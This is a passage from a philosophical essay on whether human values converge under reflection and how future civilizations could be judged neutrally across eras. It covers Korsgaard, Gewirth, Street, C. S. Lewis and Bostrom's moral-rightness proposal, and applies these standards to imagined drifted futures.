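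Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes gives people the resources to pursue what they already valued. His main example is China, where rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour and wheat farmers did not. He measured each province's collectivism with census figures such as divorces, people living alone and three-generation households. In 1982, the correlation between rice farming and collectivism was 0.18, too weak to be statistically significant. By 2020, after income per head had risen from about $100 to $10,000, it was 0.38. The rice provinces had grown slightly faster than the wheat provinces, so a lack of modernization in the rice provinces can't explain the stronger correlation.

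This evidence comes from one country and one rough index, but the mechanism is worth taking seriously. Idealization also gives people resources, namely time, knowledge and self-control. An Athenian and a modern person who each became better at living by their own ideals might easily come to differ more.

Other changes look more like a common trend. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) draws on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of everyday behaviour. It reports that norms have become more permissive but still differ between societies. Societies can change in the same direction without becoming more alike. If one moves from 20 to 40 on a scale of permissiveness and another moves from 50 to 70, they are still 30 points apart. Talhelm notes that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who thought economic development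 pushed societies in a common direction, expected them to follow parallel paths like these.

Research on education gives more support to the hope of convergence. In *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026), Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed the answers of 268,992 people in 95 countries. People with more education were culturally closer to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, while people with higher incomes did not show the same pattern. According to a London School of Economics summary, *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), educated people were significantly closer to the United States in 70 per cent of the countries.

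Education is probably the nearest thing to idealization in any of these surveys, since it gives people facts and practice in argument. An optimist could say that people who know more converge, and that Western countries happened to reach those shared views early. But Muthukrishna calls schooling a powerful system of cultural transmission and thinks school systems everywhere show their Western origins. Education was not associated with similarity to China, Russia or India.

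The study can't separate these explanations, because few modern school systems developed without Western influence. For centuries in imperial China, men from distant provinces studied the same Confucian classics to pass the same examinations, and presumably came to share many values that their uneducated neighbours did not. Few modern readers would treat their agreement as independent evidence that the classics were right.

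### Ancient and modern Rome

Modern Romans do not go to the Colosseum to watch people die. This does not by itself show that Romans gave up their ancient values through reflection, or that an ancient Roman who thought for long enough would have agreed with his modern successors.

But a city's history is nothing like one person thinking. Christian emperors, invasions, migration, centuries of papal government and the unification of Italy separate the two populations. Much of the change happened because people died and others with a different upbringing took their places. A senator of 100 BC who spent two thousand years in careful thought would have gone through none of this. If a foreign army had conquered the city and raised its children in another religion, their descendants might have held the conquerors' values, but we could not infer from this what the senator would have concluded.

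The course of history is weak evidence about E in both directions, so we also can't infer from it that the senator's values were stable. He might have given up the games after a month of reflection, for reasons that no historical Roman considered.

When people sincerely change their minds, argument may not have been the original cause. Forethought's essay describes how the Mormon Church once defended polygamy as a religious practice. The United States government put intense pressure on the church to end it, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may have excellent reasons, but argument did not lead their great-grandparents to adopt the new rule.

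### Progress or drift

Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), draws a more hopeful conclusion from history. He points to a long movement towards liberal values, which he defines as recognizing people's moral equality, respecting their dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Over several centuries, many societies abolished slavery, stopped torturing suspects in court and gave women the vote. Societies could have changed in many directions, so Huemer thinks their common direction needs explaining. He argues that the best explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and people have gradually come to see this.

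If he is right, something has been pulling people towards the same values even without idealization, and careful reflection should strengthen that pull. History would then resemble the model in which both people approach 20.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there has been moral progress on issues such as slavery, but they offer other explanations for why societies' values changed in the same direction. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could have gone differently if China had industrialized first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Industrial societies may have prospered by being liberal, an advantage that could vanish if the economy no longer needed human labour. Or international trade may have rewarded countries for conforming. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect the trend to continue.

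They also warn that modern people will naturally think history has moved in the right direction, because that history produced their values. They quote Douglas Hofstadter on friends watching a sunset from different places on a beach. Each sees a line of orange glints on the water leading straight to her own feet.

How steady the progress looks depends on what we count. Forethought's essay considers how the decline in family size might look to utilitarians who think it is good to create additional happy people. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would now have over a billion people. The essay also notes that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. Huemer could reply that he is explaining a trend in how people treat one another. But the people who benefited from that trend often protested, went on strike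 and argued for themselves, which farmed animals can't do. A process that depends on victims speaking up may stop working when the remaining victims can't speak.

cousin_it makes a similar complaint about extrapolated volition, asking what evidence we have for progress apart from the approval that modern values give to themselves. One reader answered that people use many of the same methods to work out what is true and what is right. Our factual beliefs have improved enormously, so we know the methods have improved. This seems a good reply where moral views rest on reasoning about facts, as many defences of slavery did. It doesn't show that the methods also improve our ultimate ends, because we have no independent check on those like an eclipse that arrives when astronomers predicted it.

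Another reader thought drift had played a big part in shaping human values. The first replied that a mixture of progress and drift is still a net improvement, unless the starting point was special. The other agreed, but added that some people worry that unchecked drift could eventually reverse a person's goals completely. Suppose we could measure moral quality, and that each century progress raises it by 1 unit while random drift typically moves it 5 units up or down. In the 24 centuries since Aristotle, progress adds 24 units and drift typically moves the total up or down by 5 × √24, or about 24.5. This gives about an 84 per cent chance that we are morally better than the Athenians. After 100 centuries, progress adds 100 units and drift typically moves the total up or down by 50, so the chance rises to about 98 per cent.

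So drift need not outweigh progress, as long as progress continues at the same rate. If progress stopped, drift would eventually make the earlier gains insignificant. The calculation also assumes a scale of moral quality that people in both eras would accept, so we can't use it to settle a dispute about which scale is right.

### Language models trained on old texts

A newer way to study past values is to train language models on texts from one period. ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, includes 18 models covering writing from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. Its tasks for systems meant to keep up with moral change include following values as they change, predicting the next change, and handling the feedback that occurs when a system influences the people it learns from.

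The prediction task compares a system's answers with what happened in history, so a system could do well by learning that one group has more children than another or that empires spread their religions. This would help with forecasting, but it wouldn't show what anyone would value on reflection. It is closer to extending a trend, which Yudkowsky had rejected in favour of modelling individual minds. The researchers also started from modern models and trained them further on historical texts, so a thirteenth-century model could still contain a lot of twenty-first-century material.

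Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid this with Ranke-4B, a family of models announced in 2025. They train each model from scratch on texts written before a cut-off date. The model with the earliest cut-off, 1913, has no accounts of the world wars in its training texts, so hindsight about those wars can't shape the opinions it produces on empire or military glory.

One could give models trained on texts from different periods the same arguments about judicial torture and measure whether their answers moved closer together. This would test convergence more directly than any survey, but the results would be hard to interpret. A model trained on old books imitates what people wrote, so if its answer changed after a good argument, it might only be reproducing how characters in sermons and novels respond to good arguments. Teaching it to hold a conversation could introduce modern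 habits, and even a perfect imitation would mostly represent people who could write and get published. For now, these models are better evidence about v(t) than about E(v(t)).

### How much agreement to expect

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely, even under fairly good conditions, that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. People today agree about health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure diseases. Once technology has provided everything they both want, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss. The second might think this bliss worth very little because it leaves hardly any preferences to satisfy.

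They then ask what would follow if there were no independent moral truth. Each person would idealize her values in the way she preferred, and would face many questions with no obvious single answer. They call these questions *free parameters*. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which experiences were best and which kinds of brain could produce them most efficiently. If ten such questions had two defensible answers each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible complete views. Shared human preferences might rule out some of these views, but those preferences evolved for very different tasks.

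According to Forethought's essay, agreement is somewhat more likely if there are moral truths, but most people might find those truths strange or even alien. People could learn them and not care, or avoid learning them because they didn't want to have to care. Even with a superhumanly intelligent adviser, someone might reject a conclusion that would take her ages to understand. The essay compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

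Not all of this matters for judging the far future, since a standard can specify what people would approve of under ideal conditions even if nobody would act on it. The argument about free parameters is more serious, though its force depends on how precise a verdict we need. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so on their view a small disagreement can mean a large loss of value. If we only want to know whether a future is good, bad or undecided, two people with different ideals might both call it good. They are most likely to disagree about futures that somebody has shaped precisely to suit one ideal.

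They see more promise in bargaining between people whose values have not converged. If most people wanted an ordinary sort of utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. But the dead can't take part in such a bargain because they have nothing to offer. We could include idealized Athenians, but we would have to decide what share of the galaxies to give them to bargain with.

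Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) reject the expectation of agreement more thoroughly in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*. They think much work on how artificial intelligence systems should behave relies on an unstated *axiom of rational convergence*, the assumption that rational agents who kept talking under ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics. They consider this axiom optional and doubtful, and they treat lasting disagreement as normal. On their approach, a system should adapt to the norms of each community and context, with many overlapping authorities and none in charge of everything.

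They have a good practical argument, since institutions that depend on convergence may fail badly if it doesn't happen, while institutions designed for disagreement can still work if convergence happens. But this doesn't show that Parfit's prediction is false, and their proposal is mainly a way for people with different values to live together. An Athenian and a modern person don't have to live together, but they disagree about whether the same distant future would be good, and an arrangement for keeping the peace wouldn't show which of them was right.

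## Starting from bare agency or from moral truth

Since reflection may not erase the values people start from, some philosophers have tried to do without them. One approach starts only from what anyone who acts must accept, whatever else she cares about. Ancient Athenians acted for reasons, and our descendants presumably will too, so the same demands would apply to both. Another approach appeals to moral facts that, like the planets, no generation made.

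In the earlier notation, starting from bare agency replaces v(t) with a small core that every era's values contain. Starting from moral truth drops v(t), so the verdict depends only on the future f.

### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who builds on Immanuel Kant, begins with a difference between people and other animals. A dog that wants a bone goes after it, but a person can notice that she wants something and ask whether the desire gives her a reason to act. Once she has asked, she needs a reason before she can go ahead, however strong the desire is.

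Korsgaard thinks people's reasons come from how they see themselves. For example, a psychiatrist keeps her patients' secrets because that is what psychiatrists do. Korsgaard uses the term *practical identity* for a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. She thinks we are obligated not to do what our practical identities forbid.

Korsgaard recognizes that this doesn't yet help us judge across eras. Some societies have understood the worst acts as sins in the eyes of God, and others as a loss of honour in a small social world. She says the modern idea of moral wrongness, on which a person's identity is her relation to humanity itself, belongs to the world the Enlightenment brought about. An egoist also has a practical identity, as the steward of his own interests.

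The rest of the argument is supposed to remove this relativity. A person could give up any particular identity but not all of them, because she would then have no reasons and couldn't act. If an Athenian keeps asking why he should live up to being a citizen, he will find that citizenship matters to him partly because he is an animal that needs some conception of itself. That need can support his reasons only if he thinks it matters what becomes of such animals. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value his own humanity, and that "Enlightenment morality is true."

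She illustrates the last steps with communitarians, who say that people need ties to particular communities. Someone who argues for this is pleading on behalf of all human beings, so he is no longer speaking only as a member of his own community. An Athenian who defended his city's customs by saying that everyone needs a city would likewise be pleading for everyone, including his slaves.

Korsgaard admits that consistency alone doesn't give the Athenian a reason to value his slaves' humanity as well as his own. It shows only that a slave's humanity matters to the slave as the Athenian's matters to the Athenian. She therefore turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language only one person could understand, and claims that reasons, like meanings, are shared. If a slave cries out to his master to stop, the master hears words and not just noise. Korsgaard thinks he has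 already begun to treat the slave's wish as a reason.

Both of the last two moves are doubtful. A patient values a painkiller only because he is in pain, but he doesn't have to value being in pain. Similarly, a person might need a practical identity to value anything, without having to value being an animal that needs one. Korsgaard could answer that pain only makes the painkiller useful, whereas people are the source of all value. But an Athenian who believed that glory was worth having whether or not anyone wanted it would reject that second claim.

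The claim that people share reasons also needs more argument. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to capture her queen without treating his wish as a reason to let him.

### From acting for a purpose to claiming rights

Alan Gewirth, another American philosopher, tried to derive rights from the fact that people act for purposes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument, which he first published in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Everyone who acts considers her purpose worth achieving, even if only in the sense in which a burglar considers a house worth robbing. To achieve her purposes in general, she needs *freedom*, which is control over her behaviour through her own unforced choices. She also needs *well-being*, which includes life, health and the other conditions of successful action. Gewirth thinks she must then accept five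 claims in order:

1. Freedom and well-being are goods that I can't do without.
2. I must have them.
3. Other people ought not to interfere with my having them.
4. I have a right to them.
5. Every agent has a right to them.

Gewirth calls the fourth claim prudential, not yet moral, because the agent bases it on what she needs for her own purposes. But her only ground for claiming the right is that she is an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so consistency requires her to accept that they have the right too. Under Gewirth's supreme principle, the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, she must therefore respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own. Athenian slavery violates this principle, and the argument against it doesn't rely on modern feelings about slavery, because a slaveholder who denied the principle would be contradicting himself.

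Many doubts about this argument concern the step from needing something to claiming that others ought not to take it. A burglar needs the householder to stay asleep, but he doesn't have to think that the householder ought to. Gewirth could reply that the burglar needs this for only one purpose, whereas everyone needs freedom and well-being for nearly all their purposes. He argues that an agent who claimed no right to freedom and well-being would be accepting their loss, which she can't consistently do. But she could refuse to accept that loss by fighting to keep them, without thinking that her attackers were doing anything wrong. The lovers of glory might see their enemies this way, as dangerous men with purposes of their own.

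It is also unclear why an agent should claim only what all agents need. A tyrant needs obedient subjects for most of what he does, and might claim a right to them. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) replies that prudence, as Gewirth understands it, requires each agent to identify with the role of an agent in general. This would rule out the tyrant's claim, but a tyrant who thinks of himself as exceptional has little reason to accept that conception of prudence.

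The encyclopedia acknowledges that, strictly speaking, Gewirth's argument shows only that every rational agent must accept that all agents have these rights, not that agents actually have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference. It would make no difference to neutrality either, since the result would be neutral if the people of every era had to accept these rights.

Even if all five steps worked, the principle would settle only some questions about the far future. Compare ten thousand years of peace with ten thousand years in which free and healthy volunteers fight duels to the death. The duels need not violate anyone's rights, so Gewirth's principle gives us no obvious reason to prefer the peaceful future.

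We could get more verdicts by expanding the notion of well-being. Gewirth's version already includes self-esteem, education, income, wealth, and the virtues of prudence, temperance and courage. But a hermit who has given away his property for the good of his soul might deny that wealth helps him achieve anything.

### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street shares Korsgaard's starting point but thinks almost nothing follows from it. Both are constructivists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that any truths about what we ought to do depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions of choice. Korsgaard thinks the activity of valuing commits everyone to some of the same values, but Street argues in "Constructivism about Reasons" (2008) that it commits nobody to any particular value.

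*Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) summarizes Street's theory as the view that a person has a reason to do something if doing it would withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of her other normative judgments. We test each of our values against the rest, so if we set them all aside at once, we have nothing left to test anything with.

On Street's theory, people can still make mistakes. Someone who wants to win a war, knows that he can't win without weapons and refuses to get any has gone wrong by his own standards. This is as true in Athens as in the year 10,000. But the requirement to take the means to our ends implies that a lover of glory should arm and a lover of peace should disarm, so we can't use it to decide between glory and peace.

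If Street is right, there could be *coherent eccentrics*, people whose values seem outrageous to us but who have made no factual or logical mistakes. A common example is an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer and has no conflicting aims. Korsgaard would say he fails to value the humanity from which all his reasons come, while Street accepts that he could have every reason to torture people.

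Many readers find this conclusion intolerable. *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, a discussion on exapologist's blog (2013), considers separating moral reasons from overall reasons. We could then still call torture immoral while admitting that Caligula has no overall reason to stop, but that verdict would no longer give him a reason to care about it.

Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) discusses a stranger case from Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonizing operation on Tuesday than a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this attitude is irrational in itself, even if it is consistent with everything else the man wants.

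*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that Street distinguishes two ways of understanding the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. On the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday, and on Tuesday he desperately wants to cancel it, so on Monday he may have to make sure he can't escape. He is more like a series of people at war with one another than a single coherent eccentric. On the second, he is just as indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes. He is then coherent, but it is harder to say what mistake he is making, because the pain never bothers him.

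We can also imagine a man who screams on Tuesday and wants the pain to stop, but who insists even then that avoiding Tuesday pain, however bad, isn't worth a pinprick on Wednesday. His judgments never change, so his Monday self and Tuesday self don't disagree. He is a harder case for Street because he really suffers, and it seems natural to say that his suffering gives him a reason to avoid it whatever he thinks.

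How eccentric someone seems depends on what the people around him are like. If everyone in a future society were indifferent to pain on one day a week, they might think it superstitious of us to use anaesthetics on that day. The descendants who feel no distress at a stranger's pain could also be coherent, and if they were, we could not show from the bare idea of valuing that they had gone wrong.

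### Why be an agent?

Enoch raised a different objection in 2006, which would apply even if Korsgaard or Gewirth had derived all of morality from the nature of action. He imagines a *shmagent*, who does things that closely resemble actions but lacks whatever aim or commitment agency requires. If we tell a shmagent that she is violating the rules of agency, she can reply that she isn't an agent and doesn't mind. Similarly, someone who moves a bishop like a rook isn't playing chess, but this matters only if she has a reason to play chess.

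One answer is that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. We can stop playing chess and do something else, but whatever we do instead will also be an action. Even a person who asks whether she has a reason to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is what agents do, so she can't decide the question from outside agency.

This seems right about anyone who can ask the question. But showing that something is inescapable doesn't show that it has authority over us. If someone forced you to play chess for the rest of your life, you might still have no reason to try to win.

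Inescapability helps with neutrality, because a demand that applied to every agent would apply in every era. But it helps only as long as there are agents. Long competition might favour descendants who never step back from their desires, because hesitation is a disadvantage. Korsgaard's argument applies only to minds that step back, so it would not apply to these descendants, and we would need another reason to say that they had lost something important.

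### C. S. Lewis and the generation that designs its successors

If the nature of agency doesn't provide a standard, perhaps there are moral facts that do. C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943) argues that one generation may especially need them. Carlsmith discusses the book at length.

C. S. Lewis imagines one age, perhaps the hundredth century AD, that gains enough power over human nature to decide what everyone after it will value. He calls the few people who use this power the conditioners. He says that it gives some people power over others, though we usually think of it as an increase in humanity's power. Later generations may have wonderful machines, but the conditioners will have determined how they use them.

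C. S. Lewis does not object to teachers influencing the young, as they always have, when teacher and pupil are bound by the same moral standard. He calls this standard the *Tao*, a Chinese word he uses for an objective moral law that he thinks most cultures have recognized. His example is a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. A father who believes this is passing on what he takes to be true, but one who merely finds it useful for his son to believe it is treating him as a poultry-keeper treats young birds. The conditioners can only treat people in this second way, because they regard all values, including their own, as products to manufacture.

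This is a reason to want a standard independent of both generations. The conditioners can't justify their choice by their descendants' approval, because the conditioners will have produced that approval. Nor can they appeal to their own values, unless those values have some claim on people who don't share them. Carlsmith thinks the charge of tyranny would also apply to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which on this view just gives the present generation's arbitrary preferences control of the future.

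But our need for such a standard doesn't show that it exists. Carlsmith complains that C. S. Lewis tries to frighten readers into believing in objective value, which Lewis calls the Tao, by telling them that the only alternative is tyranny. If there is no Tao, believing in it would only make the tyranny harder to notice.

Carlsmith also doubts that the alternative is tyranny. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. If you push the boulder aside, it will lead to the creation of Bob instead, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. You have chosen Bob's values, but you haven't forced anyone to change theirs, and Bob is as free to follow his values as you are to follow yours.

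This is a good answer to the charge that Bob is a slave, though it leaves open whether his existence is better than Alice's. We probably prefer Bob because we also love joy, and a lover of paperclips would have left the boulder alone. Carlsmith admits that people who reject moral facts find it hard to explain how teaching someone new ultimate values differs from merely conditioning him. They can help people see what follows from the values they already have, but a young child may not have any settled values to respect.

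Even if the Tao exists, the values of an era can affect how people describe it. C. S. Lewis quotes many cultures to support his claim that they agree, but he also suggests that only people who have absorbed the spirit of traditional morality can properly improve it. The Roman father's line about dying for one's country shows how risky this is. The poet Wilfred Owen, who died in the First World War, called that line "the old Lie". Lewis was wounded in the same war, and the two men belonged to the same country and almost the same generation.

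### Aiming at what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a way to rely on moral facts without first describing them. The makers of a superintelligent machine could tell it to do whatever is morally right and leave it to work out what that is, instead of telling it to carry out people's extrapolated wishes. They would not have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, and the machine could correct people's wishes if everybody's were bad.

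Bostrom calls this proposal *moral rightness*. If the moral facts it requires exist, its result is as neutral as possible, because no era's values are among the inputs. An Athenian and a modern programmer who gave the same instruction would get the same answer, provided they meant the same thing by "right". Arbital's version of extrapolated volition could not guarantee them the same answer.

Bostrom also considers what the machine should do if there are no such facts. Its makers could tell it to fall back on extrapolated volition or to shut itself down. The first option would bring back the disputes about who belongs in the extrapolation base.

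Another difficulty is that people might hate the right answer. If the best use of matter were to produce as much pleasure as possible, a machine that did what was right might take apart everything we care about, including us. Bostrom therefore suggests a weaker goal, *moral permissibility*. The machine would do what humanity's extrapolated volition preferred, as long as that was morally permissible. This goal is more attractive to the people giving the instructions, but their values would again help determine the outcome.

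"Whatever is right" may determine how every possible future should be judged, but without such a machine we still have to find out what is right, and the obvious way is to consult our own moral beliefs.

### How anyone could know

Street's *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (2006) gives a reason to distrust those beliefs if, as realists think, the facts are independent of us. As *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) sets it out, her argument starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. Parents who thought they should look after their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, which helps explain why most people now think so.

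Realists then have to explain how this process relates to the moral facts. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for selection to have led us to the truth, like independently guessing the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and getting them all right, which has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million. There would be no coincidence if selection favoured our moral beliefs because they were true, but Street thinks this explanation is poor science. Our ancestors had to see cliffs accurately to avoid falling off them, but the belief that parents should care for their children would have helped those children survive whether or not it was true.

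Enoch, a realist, replies that some third fact could explain why selection led us towards the truth. Suppose that survival is generally good. Selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive, so it will tend to produce beliefs in favour of things that really are good. The match between our beliefs and the moral facts is then no coincidence, even though the facts didn't cause the beliefs.

The obvious objection is that this assumes survival is good, which selection would have led us to believe whether or not it was true. A realist can answer that every inquiry has this problem. We can't prove our eyes are reliable without using them or some other sense. Carlsmith, who has often argued against moral realism, thinks the lack of access to moral facts is the strongest objection to it. But he notes that similar puzzles arise about how we know mathematics, and that solving them might make the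 objection look weaker.

Enoch's reply, if it works, shows that moral knowledge is possible, but not which era has more of it. Descendants who had come through a million more years of competition could use the same reply, and add that they had survived for much longer than we have. If we objected that competition had distorted their beliefs, they could answer that we hadn't yet had enough of it. An Athenian couldn't use this argument from selection against us, because his evolutionary history is almost the same as ours, but he and we could each still claim that our own upbringing had made us better at recognizing moral truths.

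### Neutrality and content

All these proposals face the same trade-off. If we add an assumption to those a standard starts with, all the old verdicts still follow and new ones may too. But the number of outlooks that include every assumption can only shrink or stay the same. The following table applies this to two of the earlier examples.

| What the standard starts with | Who could reject it | Athenian slavery | Ten thousand years of peace |
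|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency and taking the means to one's ends | Nobody, if Street is right about valuing | Undecided | Undecided |
| Every agent's right to freedom and well-being | People who see attackers as dangers and not as wrongdoers | Bad | Acceptable, but so are voluntary duels |
| Benevolence towards all conscious creatures | Lovers of glory, and Caligula | Bad, if it causes more misery than it prevents | Good, if people flourish |
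| The moral views of a modern liberal | Most people who have ever lived | Bad | Good |

Korsgaard and Gewirth would deny that the second row adds anything an agent could reject. If either is right, we could have the second row's verdicts with the first row's neutrality. But the objections to their arguments suggest that both arguments add something an agent could reject.

Moral facts could settle every question without depending on anyone's outlook, but people can use only the facts they believe they know, and those beliefs vary from one era to another. Appealing to moral facts therefore doesn't avoid the trade-off. The more someone claims to know about morality, the more futures he can judge, but the more people from other eras will think he has mistaken his upbringing for the truth.

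### Why follow a standard that leaves us cold?

Even if somebody found a standard that was independent of every era's values and still approved or condemned particular futures, we would want to know why we should care about its verdicts. The philosopher Peter Railton, in "Facts and Values" (1986), says that what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He thinks an account of someone's good that could completely fail to engage her would be "intolerably alienated".

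Suppose we learned that the best possible future was the one Carlsmith's galaxy-brained self preferred, where light bounces forever between tiny machines. If even our idealized selves felt nothing for this future, Railton's demand would rule out calling it good for us. We might also wonder what could oblige us to bring it about. Removing everything that came from a particular era would have left nothing in us that could respond to such a future.

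A realist can first point out that Railton is discussing what is good *for* a person. Telling the truth in court may ruin a witness's life and still be the right thing to do. Similarly, whether a future is good, or whether we ought to bring it about, may be a different question from whether it would be good for us.

The realist can add that a reason can apply to us even if we don't care about it. A man who ignores overwhelming evidence that his house is on fire still has a reason to believe that it is. The man who screams every Tuesday has a reason to avoid the operation, even though he always denies it. On this view, if a moral fact didn't move our idealized selves, the defect would be in them or in how we had idealized them, and the fact would be just as binding.

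Korsgaard finds this answer unsatisfying. She thinks realists end the search for reasons by declaring that certain things have authority and that nobody may question it. Enoch makes a similar complaint against her side. If we can ask why we should care about the rules of agency, we can presumably also ask why we should care about a moral fact. Realists reply that moral facts are facts about what we have reason to do. It makes little sense to agree that we have most reason to do something and then ask for a reason to do it.

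This reply seems sound if there are such facts and we know what they are. But it doesn't help an Athenian and a modern critic who disagree about them. Each could consistently claim that the truth binds the other whether or not it motivates him, and neither would give the other any reason to change his mind.

C. S. Lewis answers the problem of engagement with education. He thinks that a well-brought-up boy learns to love and hate the right things before he can reason about them, so that when reason comes he welcomes it as something familiar. Moral truth would then engage people who had the right upbringing. But their parents and teachers would have to recognize the right upbringing, and they could be confident but mistaken. The Roman father in Lewis's example was presumably confident, and he could have been wrong.

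## What these standards say about drifted futures

So far we have applied the standards mostly to Athenian slavery and a long peace. Four imagined futures are harder tests, because their inhabitants have moved away from our values in different ways.

In the first, *flourishing descendants* live long, healthy and affectionate lives. They have given up private property, and they copy everyone into software at age thirty, with or without the person's consent. Yudkowsky suggests both changes as things that might shock people today in an otherwise good future.

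The second future contains *competing workers*. Bostrom (2004) explains in *The Future of Human Evolution* how they might arise. Once minds can run as software, a population that copies itself freely might double within days, faster than any economy can grow. Average income falls towards subsistence, and the workers who do best are those who never want to stop. They are conscious but spend their lives on drab, repetitive tasks, perhaps improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar economy of minds copied from human brains in *The Age of Em* (2016), though he is less gloomy about it.

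The third is a *mindless economy*, also from Bostrom. People who exist as software start paying a specialist firm to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make their decisions about their own lives. More efficient competitors gradually replace those who still do these things themselves. In the end the economy is rich and inventive, but only specialized modules remain, in combinations that aren't conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

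The fourth belongs to *paperclip lovers*. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a peaceful civilization that spends all its resources on paperclips and contains no suffering but very little happiness. We can add that its members are conscious, know all the relevant facts and have consistent aims. Paperclips stand for any goal we don't care about.

### The flourishing descendants

Some of our shock at compulsory copying could rest on a factual mistake. If we think the copies aren't conscious, but they are, Firth's observer won't share our horror. He also knows how people feel the night before they are copied and the morning after. But he might know everything about the original brain and the copy and still have to decide whether the person has survived or a double has replaced her.

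An observer who is normal by today's standards may also object that nobody asked her permission. One who is normal by the descendants' standards would find that objection as odd as most of us would find a complaint that nobody asks children before teaching them to read. If the two disagree, Firth's definition, read literally, implies that the custom is neither right nor wrong.

Smith's spectator imagines being thirty and about to enter the machine. If he keeps his own upbringing, he is terrified and the woman's cheerfulness seems almost mad, but if he imagines having had hers, he is cheerful too. Smith wanted the spectator to take account of people's circumstances, but he also condemned the Greeks for exposing infants, a custom they had grown up with. The spectator has to know whether compulsory copying is more like exposing infants or more like an unfamiliar style of architecture, and he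 can't learn that from sympathy alone.

Under extrapolated volition, people of today would have a long time to get used to the idea. Some might come to want the custom, while others might always insist on consent. If they stayed divided, Yudkowsky's procedure would leave the matter open. The descendants' own extrapolated volition would presumably favour the custom, unless it rested on a mistake.

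### The competing workers

If the workers are exhausted and miserable, the standards mostly agree. An observer with normal human sympathy condemns their future, Smith's spectator shares their misery, and the workers themselves would want to escape. But competition might favour workers who didn't mind such a life, since misery distracts people from their work.

Bostrom thinks that even if the workers were content, their world would be "radically impoverished", because it would lack humour, love, games, art, sport and the other things people enjoy for their own sake. A contented worker could reply that he has only listed what an earlier species enjoyed. Firth's ideal observer knows exactly how content she is, but his reaction depends on whether he is normal for people who value play or for people who don't.

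Smith says we pity a man who has lost his reason, even if the man laughs and sings and has no idea that anything is wrong. We imagine what we would feel in his situation if we could keep our present judgment. The spectator can pity the contented workers in the same way, by imagining how much *he* would miss dancing, but they could pity him just as sincerely for wasting so much of his life at parties.

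Campbell's benevolent observer might even prefer the workers' future, because he counts everybody's welfare and there are so many workers. If 100 trillion workers have one unit of welfare each, their total is 100 trillion units, while 10 billion leisured people with 1,000 units each have a total of only 10 trillion. But we can't set a worker's welfare at 1, rather than −1 or 500, without already having a view about how good contented drudgery is.

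Extrapolating the values of people today would probably protect leisure, but extrapolating those of the future workers might work against it, because Yudkowsky's procedure makes people more like who they wish they were. A worker who occasionally daydreams may wish she didn't, and the procedure would then model her as someone who doesn't.

### The mindless economy

Most of us would call the mindless economy a disaster, but the standards don't easily give that verdict, which is surprising. Firth's observer can vividly imagine any experience, and this future contains none. He may find it desolate if he is otherwise a normal human being. Campbell's observer would have nobody's welfare to favour. He would rank the mindless economy below a happy future and above a future full of torture, so he would consider it a loss only by comparison with something better.

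Smith's spectator can't share feelings that nobody has. Smith also gives us a reason to distrust our gloom about the mindless economy. He thinks we pity the dead, who feel nothing, because we imagine our own living minds inside their bodies. Our gloom may likewise come partly from imagining how lonely we would be in that economy. Sympathy is therefore poor evidence that the end of consciousness would be a loss, though it might still be one.

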